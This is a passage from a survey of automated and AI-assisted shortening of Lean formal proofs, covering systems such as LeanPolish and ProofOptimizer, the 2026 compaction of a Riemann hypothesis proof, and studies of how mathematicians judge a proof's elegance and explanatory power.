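Gu and colleagues first ran a linter that only deletes tactics that do nothing, so its savings understate how much a program can shorten proofs without a language model. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a more thorough program. Wherever a tactic completes part of a proof, the program tries a fixed list of fifteen automatic tactics and keeps the first that completes the same part in less space. It also deletes facts that the proof never uses and merges near-duplicate claims into one general claim. Lean checks the result after every pass.

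Of LeanPolish's edits, 51.6% were deletions, 47.6% replaced one tactic with another and only 0.8% generalized a repeated claim, so almost all of its work is clean-up. When run until nothing changed, it removed 27.5% of the tokens in 351 miniF2F proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, and 16.1% in 19 proofs from PutnamBench. ProofOptimizer reduced mean proof length by 78% on miniF2F and 45% on PutnamBench. The test sets differ, and LeanPolish deliberately avoids some edits, such as replacing an explicitly named lemma with an automatic tactic. Still, the comparison suggests that local clean-up explains about a third of ProofOptimizer's savings. Judging by the printed examples, most of the rest comes from replacing whole stretches of argument with automatic tactics.

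Bourigault also examined what a language model learns from LeanPolish's edits. A model trained to pick the successful tactic from those LeanPolish had tried was right every time. But Bourigault noticed that LeanPolish stops at its first success, so the successful tactic is always the last one it tried. A rule that picks the last tactic without looking at the theorem also scores 100%. Bourigault then recorded the outcome of every tactic on the menu. The trained model now chose the best one in 70.1% of cases, compared with 51.0% when it wasn't shown what remained to be proved. It had learned something about the mathematics, but trying the menu in order and keeping the first success did better, at 76.9%.

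Two seven-billion-parameter models trained to make the edits achieved between 92% and 98% of LeanPolish's savings at the places where LeanPolish had found something to change, and never saved more than it did at any of them. The advantage of training disappeared when the models edited complete proofs. After one pass of LeanPolish over the PutnamBench proofs, further editing by a trained model raised the total saving to 9.0%, while editing by the same model without that training, shown only four examples, raised it to 9.3%. Training did help a model that rewrote whole proofs, raising its saving from 2.8% to 5.5%, but repeated passes of LeanPolish alone saved about three times as much.

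ProofOptimizer trained on shorter proofs it found itself, rather than imitating a fixed program. Bourigault tried one round of such self-training on a LeanPolish-trained editor, and its success rate fell slightly, from 74.9% to 72.9% or 70.7% depending on which edits it used. The experiment was small, however, and Gu and colleagues saw gains in every round. Bourigault's comparison with an untrained model given the same number of attempts and the same checks is a useful precaution. By that standard, training added 16 percentage points to ProofOptimizer's best-of-32 reduction in proof length on miniF2F and 6 on PutnamBench.

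### Human-written mathlib proofs

On the Lean forum, Junyan Xu welcomed ProofOptimizer as "finally" a model for golfing (shortening) proofs, but said that Gu and colleagues didn't seem to have tried it on mathlib. Bolton Bailey asked what would happen if someone did. Two later experiments with other systems suggest that mathlib's proofs would get only slightly shorter.

Bourigault ran LeanPolish on 5,789 mathlib files. It changed 2,233 of them but removed only 0.27% of the tokens, evidently because mathlib's reviewers and linters had left little to clean up. LeanPolish also leaves named lemmas alone, and human authors name many of their lemmas.

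Ahuja and colleagues tested ImProver 2, a model that can rewrite whole proofs. Like ProofOptimizer, it has seven billion parameters and was trained on its own attempts. It learned from pairs of attempts at the same theorem, such as a shorter valid proof and a longer one, or a valid proof and a failure, with training making the better one more likely. Across the whole test set of human-written proofs, the model removed an average of 0.330 tactics per proof, up from 0.118 before training. The average was 0.016 for mathlib's theorems, or about one tactic for every sixty proofs, and 1.283 for a library of formalized physics.

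So the reductions of 80% or 90% on machine-written proofs largely reflect how bad those proofs were. A stronger model might still do better on mathlib. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, given the same background information about each proof, removed 0.875 tactics per proof over the whole test set, but Ahuja and colleagues don't report its result for mathlib alone.

### General-purpose models take over

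By 2026, general-purpose models that had not been trained to shorten proofs had overtaken ProofOptimizer. Lu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, in a system called Lean Refactor. They first had another language model compare over 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs and extract 9,237 reusable strategies, each with a description of when and how to apply it. For a new proof, the system retrieves the strategies that seem to fit. Gemini then plans changes, makes them one at a time and fixes the errors that Lean reports.

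On the same proofs that Gu and colleagues used, Lean Refactor reduced proof length by an average of 88.4% on miniF2F and 70.4% on PutnamBench, compared with ProofOptimizer's 87.9% and 57.2%. It called its model at most 30 times per theorem, compared with ProofOptimizer's 2,432 attempts, though its model was much more capable. Without the stored strategies, it still shortened PutnamBench proofs by 62.0%. When the planning step was also removed, the reduction fell to 37.0%, because the model got stuck trying to fix its errors in long proofs. The improvement on long proofs therefore came from both planning and a better model.

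In *Par for the Proof*, Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) went further with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which could test its attempts in Lean as it worked, at a cost of at most $3 per proof. Most of their test proofs came from research and software projects, but ten came from PutnamBench and had between 1,084 and 5,464 tokens each. The model cut these ten from 27,324 tokens to 874 in total, a reduction of 96.8%. The average reduction per proof was slightly lower, at 96.4%, so longer proofs did not shrink by a smaller fraction, as they had with ProofOptimizer. Ten proofs are a small sample, but they suggest that ProofOptimizer's trouble with long proofs came from the model rather than the proofs.

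Rao and colleagues also wrote a clean-up program that works without a language model. Judging by its scores on fifteen practice proofs, it reduced length and heartbeats by an average of about 16%, compared with about 89% for the model. Running the program after the model had finished produced almost no further reduction. On most proofs, the model reached the final structure within its first eight turns and made only small refinements after that.

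### When the argument changes

GPT-6.1 Sol shortened one of those ten proofs in a way the clean-up program could not. Putnam 1964 B2 concerns a collection of subsets of an n-element set in which any two members overlap and every subset outside the collection is disjoint from at least one member. The problem asks for a proof that the collection has 2ⁿ⁻¹ members, half of all the subsets. The original proof took 294 lines and 1,754 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol reduced it to 27 tokens by citing a mathlib theorem, which states that an overlapping collection contains half of all the subsets if and only if no other subset can be added while keeping every pair overlapping. The rest of the new proof is a little arithmetic and some translation between the two ways of stating the condition.

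Rao and colleagues give this as a typical example of the model's rewrites. The model did much more than clean up the proof, because it had to recognize that an unfamiliar-looking problem was a known theorem restated. But the new proof is short mainly because mathlib contains the hard part. Someone who didn't know why the theorem holds would learn less from these 27 tokens than from a page of ordinary prose.

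*Proof-Refactor*, the system that splits machine-written proofs into separate lemmas, produced a change that a mathematician would more readily call an improvement. The task in Putnam 1968 B6 is to prove that, for any sequence K₁, K₂, ... of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals lies inside none of them. (A set is compact if, whenever open sets cover it, finitely many of those sets still cover it.) The standard argument is to pick a rational qₙ outside each Kₙ, with the qₙ approaching 0. The set containing 0 and all the qₙ is then compact but lies inside none of the Kₙ.

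Much of the original 86-line proof showed that this set is compact by constructing the finite cover by hand. An ordinary coding agent moved this construction into a separate lemma, almost unchanged, and saved two lines. *Proof-Refactor* replaced the construction. One new lemma states that, in any space with a notion of distance, a sequence converges to a point if its nth term is within 1/(n + 1) of that point. Mathlib already includes the fact that a convergent sequence together with its limit forms a compact set. A second lemma states that every nonempty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set. The resulting proof has 52 lines and gives a better reason for the compactness, and other proofs can use its two new lemmas.

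Length alone would have been a poor measure of this kind of improvement. On twelve proofs from the 2025 Putnam competition, *Proof-Refactor* removed 4.5% of the words and the ordinary coding agent removed 8.3%, but a language model used as a judge rated *Proof-Refactor* higher on average for quality, 4.27 against 3.96. The largest difference was in how clearly and generally it stated its lemmas. The judge is fallible, and its choice of the better version matched that of human reviewers on 75% of a sample of 28 problems.

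## Shortening research-level proofs in 2026

The longest proof that Gu and colleagues shortened filled a few thousand lines. In November 2026, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude, the company's model, to shorten a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was about 17 million lines long. The hypothesis had been the most famous open problem in mathematics until it was proved five days earlier.

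The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function except −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude and released it in Lean on 20 November. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis are correct.

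*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into an estimate and two well-understood steps. Almost all the difficulty is in the estimate, which relies on several large theories from modern number theory. It concerns sums over the prime powers up to x, with the expected value subtracted. For any small ε, it bounds a certain combination of these sums by x^(½+9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be arbitrarily large. An analytic argument then shows that this bound is incompatible with a zero whose real part is greater than ½. Finally, the symmetry of the functions rules out zeros whose real part is less than ½.

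### Why deleting unused code barely helped

The baseline was very long even for a proof of this difficulty. Alpöge had also generated a prose version of about 60,000 pages, and he bet that most of the material was unnecessary. He had initially given its length as more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called that number a joke.

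*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A community project called rh-trim tried to shorten the proof. According to the Chinese-language news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), the project found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including much established mathematics that nobody had put into Lean before. The project then looked for dead code, meaning code that the final theorems never use, directly or indirectly. Deleting all of it would have saved at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

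Deleting dead code removes only a narrow kind of waste. Suppose one file proves, with great effort, that some quantity is at most 5, and another file uses this only to conclude that it is at most 10. A program that deletes dead code leaves both files alone because every line is in use, even though a much cruder argument would have proved the bound of 10. The map of the code shows that every file except the main one is imported by at least one other file.

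### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Sernau and colleagues posted their version on 25 November, in a compact edition and a readable one. The table gives Jay's figures for both. Jay puts the original at 14.7 million lines without explaining the figure. It is probably the count without blank lines and comments, since Sernau also put the original at about 15 million.

| Version | Lines of code | All lines | Files |
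|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7 million | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

Jay calculated a saving of 99.56% by comparing all the lines of the original with only the code of the compact edition. The saving is 99.48% if only code is counted in both, and 99.35% if all lines are counted in both. By these two matching counts, the original is between 150 and 200 times as long as the compact edition.

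The compact proof establishes the same five theorems as the original, with identical statements. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already checked the original, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact proof also passed every check. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and six different kernels accepted it.

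According to Jay, the original proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful Amazon server, while the new version takes one or two hours on a 12-core machine with 24 gigabytes of memory if mathlib is already compiled. Some of ProofOptimizer's short proofs reduced the text by giving the computer more work, but this one is both shorter and faster to check.

### What Sernau and Claude changed

Sernau said he couldn't reveal much about the method. According to Jay, part of it was to unroll the definitions until he had a long, flat proof, look for simplifications there, and then roll the definitions back up. This let him simplify across file boundaries. In the example above, someone who sees both files as one argument will notice that the bound of 5 is stronger than necessary.

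Unrolling resembles Gentzen's removal of lemmas, and rolling up resembles cut introduction, but Sernau simplified the proof between the two steps. He can't have unrolled it all the way to the axioms, because the result would have been impossibly long, so a person or Claude had to choose which lemmas to expand.

Some parts needed completely new arguments. Sernau's example was removing the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about the number systems formed by adding roots of unity to the rational numbers. Lean accepted the original proof with no extra axioms, so that proof can't have assumed the conjecture.

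Jay, citing the project's description, says Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation while the researchers supplied direction and suggestions. Unrolling the definitions may well have been one of those suggestions. If so, the researchers and Claude divided the work in a similar way to Kinyon and Prover9, except that Claude also produced new mathematics where the old argument was too roundabout.

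Nobody has published a breakdown of the savings, but the line counts indicate that dense writing explains only a small part of them. The readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one, yet it is still about 49 times shorter than the original. If the two editions follow the same argument, as their similar numbers of files suggest, packing more into each line accounts for a factor of about four.

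The final argument also shrank a great deal. If rh-trim measured its 6.6% in lines, the final argument originally had about 1.1 million lines, roughly ten times as many as the entire compact edition. The background material shrank even more, from some 16 million lines to less than one hundredth of that. Some of it was probably padding. But a new argument can also make a whole theory unnecessary, along with every file that only developed that theory, so a few new ideas could account for millions of the lines removed. Rubinstein describes the new version as a rewriting of the original development, which suggests that the main line of argument stayed the same.

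A proof shorter than the compact edition is probably possible. Jay quotes a commenter, jychang, who was rewriting the original with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription and had reached 35,000 lines with about 70% of the proof done. At that rate, the finished version would have had about 50,000 lines. The last 30% might have been the hardest, and an unfinished proof could still contain a gap, but the attempt suggests that shortening the proof substantially didn't require Anthropic's resources.

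### Shorter, but still hard to read

Sernau and colleagues also published a second edition four times as long as the shortest version, evidently because they didn't think the shortest would be the clearest. This readable edition has more explicit structure, documentation and a guide for the reader. But when they released the two editions, no mathematician had read the proof from beginning to end, and no paper accompanied it.

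Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This estimate is scaled down from a figure of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge later disowned. Starting from 60,000 pages would give about 310. Neither estimate is very reliable, because a line of the compact edition contains more than a line of the original.

An exposition that Rubinstein is drafting with the help of Claude and two other AI systems is a better guide to the written length. It covers only the zeta function and follows the original proof rather than the shortened one. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The draft is still far from complete. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright.

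There may also be a human proof to compare it with. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claims to prove the generalized hypothesis. Many number theorists were withholding judgement at the time. In the same report, the number theorist Maksym Radziwill objects that Alpöge's Lean proof doesn't answer the question "why?". Shortening the proof by a factor of 150 does not by itself meet that objection.

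### Smaller proofs, different baselines

Claude improved on machine-written work in the Riemann case, but the baseline in the Majority-of-Three paper was a human proof. Majority-of-Three is a simple machine learning method that trains three classifiers and outputs whatever at least two of them predict. Language models found a shorter proof of a theorem about this method than the human one when given hints, but failed to prove it at all without them. A hint can supply the step that makes a theorem hard, and the remaining task may be to find an efficient way to carry out a known plan. The models were good at that task, but the result doesn't show that they understood the problem more deeply than the people who first solved it.

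Aristotle, the AI prover whose Olympiad solutions appeared in Aryal's comparison, wrote both proofs for Erdős problem 728. The problem asks when a!·b! can divide n!·(a + b − n)! even though a + b is noticeably larger than n. Aristotle produced a Lean proof and then ran again with that proof as its starting point, much as Prover9 did in Kinyon's reruns. As with ProofOptimizer's test proofs, the baseline was unedited machine output, so a large reduction in length may mostly reflect flaws in the first proof.

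Erdős problem 1196 shows how much of a formal proof's length can have nothing to do with its idea. Call a set of whole numbers primitive if no member divides another. The problem asks whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over a primitive set is at most 1, apart from an error that vanishes as the smallest member of the set grows. An informal proof fits on about a page, and one way to see why it can be so short is to imagine a random walk on the whole numbers:

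1. From n, the walk moves to n/q, where q is a power of a prime p and divides n. It chooses each such q with probability log p / log n. These probabilities add up to 1, because log n is the sum of log p over all the prime powers q that divide n.
2. Each number the walk visits divides all the earlier ones. The walk can therefore meet a primitive set at most once.
3. With suitable starting points, the walk visits each large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a). The probabilities for a primitive set can't add up to more than 1, so the sum in the problem can't exceed 1 by more than a small error.

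Only the third step of the proof needs real calculation, and the estimates it uses are standard. Yet the Lean version had 7,200 lines before editing cut it to 4,000. A simpler idea is unlikely to explain this 44% reduction, because the proof's idea already fits on a page. Most of the lines deal with estimates that a trained reader would accept at once or look up.

For the unit distance problem, Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ > 0. An OpenAI model disproved this, and mathematicians then improved the disproof. The model had the decisive idea, since the conjecture had stood for decades, but it had not found the best way to use it. Finding a proof and improving one are evidently separate abilities. The Majority-of-Three result also suggests this, since those models could improve a proof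 that they could not find.

### Lines of code and pages of prose

A formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of code. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, including the companion paper he wrote with Richard Taylor, takes up 129 journal pages, so the formalization has about 100,000 lines per page. The corresponding figure for Erdős problem 1196 is about 4,000.

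Wiles's papers cite results from decades of earlier work, and a formal proof has to include every one of them that its library lacks. The problem about primitive sets needs far less background, so the gap doesn't mean that Wiles wrote 25 times more densely. For the same reason, the length of a formal proof is an unreliable guide to how hard the theorem is. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis was longer than the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem until Sernau and Claude rewrote it. It is now less than 1% as long, but that doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis the easier theorem.

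## How mathematicians judge the elegance of a proof

Many mathematicians have said that elegant or beautiful proofs are short and simple. If they are right, a program that shortens proofs usually makes them more elegant, and a token count is a rough measure of elegance. Hilbert asked for criteria of simplicity but never supplied any. Other mathematicians and philosophers have since tried to say what makes a proof good, and researchers have recently tested some of their answers on working mathematicians.

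### Hardy, Erdős and Rota

The English number theorist G. H. Hardy gave the best-known account of what makes a proof elegant in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). His examples were the ancient Greek proofs that there are infinitely many primes and that √2 is irrational. He found a high degree of unexpectedness in both, combined with inevitability and economy. The argument takes a surprising form, the reader can't escape the conclusion, and the tools are very simple for so large a result. Hardy also wanted the theorem to be significant, general and deep. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) lists these six criteria and connects economy with the classical ideal of beauty as simplicity.

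Of the six qualities, a token count could reflect only economy, and it reflects that badly. Hardy thought that working through a list of cases was one of the duller forms of argument. ProofOptimizer's short proof about two numbers with greatest common divisor 8 worked through cases, so it used few tokens but was dull by Hardy's standard.

The mathematician Paul Erdős talked of a book in which God keeps the perfect proof of every theorem. Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler published an approximation of this book, *Proofs from THE BOOK*, based partly on Erdős's suggestions. Erdős gave examples of perfect proofs but no definition, so his standard depends on mathematicians recognizing a perfect proof when they see one.

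The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota thought that mathematicians talk about beauty to avoid a harder subject. *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) quotes him calling such talk "a copout from confronting the logic of enlightenment". Understanding a proof usually takes long and painful work, but according to Rota, mathematicians remember it as a light bulb coming on and call the proof beautiful. He thought they avoid the word "enlightening" because they dislike concepts that come in degrees, as enlightenment does. He used "elegance" for something more superficial, the way an author presents a proof. In his terms, shortening a proof could make it more elegant without making it more beautiful.

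*Mathematicians Versus Philosophers on Mathematical Beauty* accuses philosophers of wanting to explain beauty away and recommends trusting the mathematicians. But the mathematicians Hardy and Rota disagreed with each other about mathematical beauty.

### Zagier's sentence

Fermat's two squares theorem states that every prime of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares; for example, 13 = 3² + 2². Hardy ranked it among the finest theorems of arithmetic but regretted that only a fairly expert reader could follow any of its proofs. In a survey that David Wells published in 1990, some mathematicians gave the theorem a lower score because it lacked a simple proof. Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof the same year.

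The proof uses involutions, which are functions that return every element to where it started when applied twice. An involution on a finite set pairs up the elements it doesn't leave fixed, so the number of fixed elements is odd exactly when the set has an odd number of elements.

Take the set of all triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers for which x² + 4yz = p. Zagier's first involution is

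```
(x, y, z)  →  (x + 2z,  z,  y − x − z)    if x < y − z
              (2y − x,  y,  x − y + z)    if y − z < x < 2y
              (x − 2y,  x − y + z,  y)    if x > 2y
```

The second involution swaps y and z. In the version restated in *Formal verification of Zagier's one-sentence proof* (Dubach and Mühlböck, 2021), Zagier asserts that the first involution has exactly one fixed point. The set therefore has an odd number of elements, so the second involution must have a fixed point too. At that point y = z, which gives p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)².

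For p = 13 there are only three triples:

| Triple | Case that applies | First involution gives | Swapping y and z gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | y − z < x < 2y | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 1) |
| (1, 3, 1) | x < y − z | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| (3, 1, 1) | x > 2y | (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |

The first involution fixes (1, 1, 3) and pairs the other two triples. The swap fixes (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 4 · 1 · 1 = 3² + 2².

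Zagier left several checks to the reader:

- **Every triple falls under one of the cases.** If x were equal to y − z, then p would be (y + z)². If x were equal to 2y, then p would be 4y(y + z). Neither is prime.
- **The first involution stays within the set and undoes itself.** In the first case, (x + 2z)² + 4z(y − x − z) simplifies to x² + 4yz, and the other two cases are similar. The first and third cases reverse each other, and the middle case reverses itself.
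- **It has exactly one fixed point.** The first case increases x and the third reduces it, so a fixed point has to fall under the middle case, with x = y. Then p = x(x + 4z). Since p is prime, x = 1 and z = k, which leaves only (1, 1, k).

Zagier's proof does well by Hardy's standards because it is unexpected, nobody can dispute the conclusion, and it needs little more than the idea of counting in pairs. According to *Windmills of the minds* (2021), it caused a sensation, but someone also called the first involution "black magic". Dubach and Mühlböck find it unclear how anyone would think of such a map. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) cite it as a proof that is easy to verify but hard to understand. A reader can check every line without knowing which step is the main idea or why Zagier chose that set.

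Zagier's one-sentence proof is short partly because he left out steps, which is the trick Frege warned about. It condenses a proof that Roger Heath-Brown published in 1984. Dubach and Mühlböck also formalized a more recent proof by David Christopher, which uses four sets instead of one and is too long for one sentence. They think it convinces most readers faster, because the steps it leaves out really are elementary.

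A picture takes away much of the mystery. Dubach and Mühlböck trace it to a paper by A. Spivak. For each triple, draw a square of side x and attach a y-by-z rectangle to each of its sides, like the sails of a windmill, with the edge of length y against the square. The total area is x² + 4yz, which is p. Here are two of the three windmills for 13, with S marking the central square and a, b, c and d the rectangles:

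```
  (3, 1, 1)          (1, 3, 1)

  . a . . .          . a . . .
  . S S S b          . a b b b
  . S S S .          . a S c .
  d S S S .          d d d c .
  . . . c .          . . . c .
```

The two windmills have the same outline, and the first involution exchanges them. The remaining triple, (1, 1, 3), is a cross with four arms, each three cells long. No other windmill has that outline, so the involution maps this triple to itself. For any prime of the form 4k + 1, every outline belongs to exactly two windmills except the cross, which belongs to one.

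The two involutions can also be used to find the squares, as *Windmills of the minds* explains. For 13, the search starts from the cross, (1, 1, 3), and applies them in turn. Swapping gives (1, 3, 1), the first involution turns this into (3, 1, 1), and another swap changes nothing, so the search ends. In general, the path can't loop and can only end at a triple that the swap leaves fixed.

Dubach and Mühlböck didn't need the picture for their formal proof in Rocq (then called Coq). Their tactics apply the first involution twice and check each of the nine combinations of cases by calculation. This made the hardest part for a person easy to automate, but the obvious fact about counting in pairs needed a careful proof of its own. The windmills help a reader most, but keeping them wouldn't help a program shorten a formal proof.

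### Proofs that explain

A longer proof of the same theorem shows much more clearly why the form 4k + 1 matters. It uses the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1.

1. If p = 4k + 1, there is a number m for which p divides m² + 1. This is a standard fact, and it fails for every prime of the form 4k + 3. For 13, m can be 5, since 5² + 1 = 26.
2. Among the Gaussian integers, m² + 1 factors as (m + i)(m − i). So p divides this product, but it divides neither factor, because 1/p is not a whole number.
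3. Gaussian integers factor into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. A prime that divides a product must therefore divide one of the factors. Since p doesn't, it is no longer prime among the Gaussian integers and must split into two factors.
4. Call a² + b² the norm of a + bi. The norm of a product is the product of the norms. The norm of p is p², so each of its two factors has norm p. If one of them is a + bi, then p = a² + b². For 13, the factors are 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i.

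A prime is therefore a sum of two squares when it splits in the Gaussian integers. Dubach and Mühlböck note that a formal version of this proof takes more code than Zagier's because it first has to establish the properties of the Gaussian integers, but they consider the technique more robust and canonical. In a library that already has those properties, the Gaussian proof could well be shorter.

Philosophers call a proof explanatory if it shows why a theorem is true and not only that it is true, but they disagree about what this requires. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof uses a "characterising property" of an object in the theorem, which distinguishes it from related objects, and lets the reader see that the result depends on that property. The reader should then be able to follow how the theorem changes if the property changes.

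The Gaussian proof fits this description well. Replacing i with √−2 gives a similar theorem about a² + 2b², because unique factorization still holds. With √−5, unique factorization fails, since 6 is both 2 · 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The corresponding theorem fails too, since 3 divides 1² + 5 but doesn't have the form a² + 5b². Zagier's method doesn't adapt as easily. To prove a result about a² + 2b², Terence Jackson needed a new involution with five cases, and Dubach and Mühlböck know of no picture that explains it.

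Michael Resnik and David Kushner offered two counterexamples to Steiner's account. One is a proof that meets his definition but doesn't seem to explain anything. The other, a proof that a continuous function can't get from a negative value to a positive one without passing through zero, fails the definition but seems to leave nothing unexplained. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu objected that both sides were relying on their own intuitions. They instead used a proof whose author, Alfred Pringsheim, had said it gave the true reason for the result.

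Philip Kitcher thought that whether a proof explains its theorem depends on the rest of mathematics. On his view, the best way to organize a subject is to derive as many results as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, and a proof is explanatory if it follows one of those patterns. Factoring in a larger number system is such a pattern, since number theorists use it often. Kitcher's idea resembles compression, but it minimizes the number of argument patterns across the whole subject, so an explanatory proof may be longer than other proofs of the same theorem.

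Marc Lange starts from what a reader finds striking about the theorem. One of his examples uses the six-digit numbers formed by taking the three digits in any row, column or diagonal of a calculator keypad, in either direction, and then repeating them backwards, as in 123321 or 147741. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. Dividing each by 37 proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. A better proof notes that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then 111,111a + 12,210d, which equals 1,221(91a + 10d), and 1,221 is 33 · 37. For Lange, the second proof explains the theorem because it traces the divisibility shared by all sixteen numbers to another property they share, the even spacing of the three digits used to form them.

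A Lean user given the list of numbers could prove the claim with one word, *decide*, a tactic that settles such questions by computation. The explanatory proof would be longer by any measure of text.

### Do mathematicians find simple proofs beautiful?

Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians at American universities to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. The 255 participants included 146 doctoral students and 86 faculty members. A factor analysis, which groups adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together, produced four independent dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. A fifth group consisted of words like "crude" that hardly anyone applied to their proof. "Beautiful" and "elegant" belonged to aesthetics, while "simple" marked the low end of intricacy.

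The correlations with "beautiful" are more direct evidence. Here 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two adjectives rank the proofs identically.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| efficient | 0.33 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| minimal | 0.12 |
| simple | 0.08 |

The figure for "simple" was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The figure for "elegant" and "simple" was only slightly higher, at 0.15, although the geometer Michael Atiyah had called elegance and simplicity more or less synonymous.

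Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so mathematicians who try to think of a beautiful proof tend to come up with a simple one. Inglis and Aberdein also distrust what people say about their own reasons. In one psychological experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice, but the experimenters handed some of them the photograph they had rejected. About three-quarters of the time, these participants didn't notice, and they often gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

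The study shows that mathematicians use "beautiful" and "simple" for different qualities, but it provides much less evidence about length. "Short" wasn't among the 80 adjectives, and because participants didn't identify their proofs, nobody could measure their length. A short proof can also be far from simple, as Zagier's is for many readers.

Rota's account fits the ratings a little better than the classical one, since "enlightening" correlated fairly closely with "beautiful". But 73% of participants chose one of the three middle ratings for "beautiful", so beauty seems to come in degrees after all. Rota also separated beauty from elegance, whereas participants' ratings of the two were more closely correlated than those of any other pair of adjectives. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) asked undergraduates how well they understood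 a proof and also tested them on it. Students who thought they understood the proof tended to rate it as more beautiful, but their scores on two tests of understanding had almost no relation to their ratings. If experts are similar, the feeling of enlightenment may contribute to a proof's appeal whether or not the reader has learned anything.

### How far mathematicians agree

Participants in the first study each rated a different proof, but for *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein gave 112 mathematicians the same one, from Aigner and Ziegler's book. The theorem states that if finitely many points don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof starts with a line through at least two of the points and a point off that line, chosen so that the distance between them is as small as possible. If the line contained three of the points,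 two of them would lie on the same side of the spot on the line nearest to the chosen point, possibly with one at that spot. The one nearer the spot would then be closer to the line joining the other to the chosen point than the chosen point is to the original line, which contradicts the choice of the smallest distance.

Aigner and Ziegler called this proof "simply the best", but 60.4% of the mathematicians scored it below the midpoint for aesthetics and 31.5% scored it above. The mathematicians fell into three groups. The largest, with 51 members, found the proof attractive, precise, useful and not at all intricate. Another 25 found it useful but unattractive and imprecise, and the remaining 36 gave it low scores on everything. Neither research area nor career stage predicted these judgments.

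Sa and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by asking mathematicians to compare proofs instead of rating them. They showed 31 British mathematicians pairs from a set of eight proofs and asked which was more beautiful. The combined answers ranked Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes first. To check the ranking's reliability, they repeatedly split the mathematicians into two groups and compared the groups' rankings, which correlated at 0.64 on average. Sa and colleagues suspect the earlier disagreement arose because people use rating scales differently.

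Strict marking can only be part of the answer, because a strict marker gives low scores for everything. That would fit the group of 36, but not the 25 who found the proof useful and unattractive. Averaging can also make groups agree even when the individuals in them disagree a lot. In *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty* (Johnson and Steinerberger, 2019), people recruited online rated how similar four mathematical arguments were to four landscape paintings. The standard measure of group consistency was 0.93 out of 1, but the typical participant's ranking had a correlation of only 0.22 with everyone else's.

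The reputation of a proof's source also affects some mathematicians' judgments. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, a later experiment with 203 mathematicians, Inglis and Aberdein told half the participants that the proof came from Aigner and Ziegler's book. Sa and colleagues report that pure mathematicians who knew this rated the proof more highly than those who didn't, while applied mathematicians were unaffected.

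Mathematicians may agree more about explanation than about beauty. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare how well several proofs of the same proposition explained it, and found extremely high agreement. Some of the judgments contradicted philosophers' claims about certain types of proof. Of these studies, this one is the closest to comparing a shortened proof with the original, since those two proofs also establish the same theorem.

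### How much of elegance is shortness?

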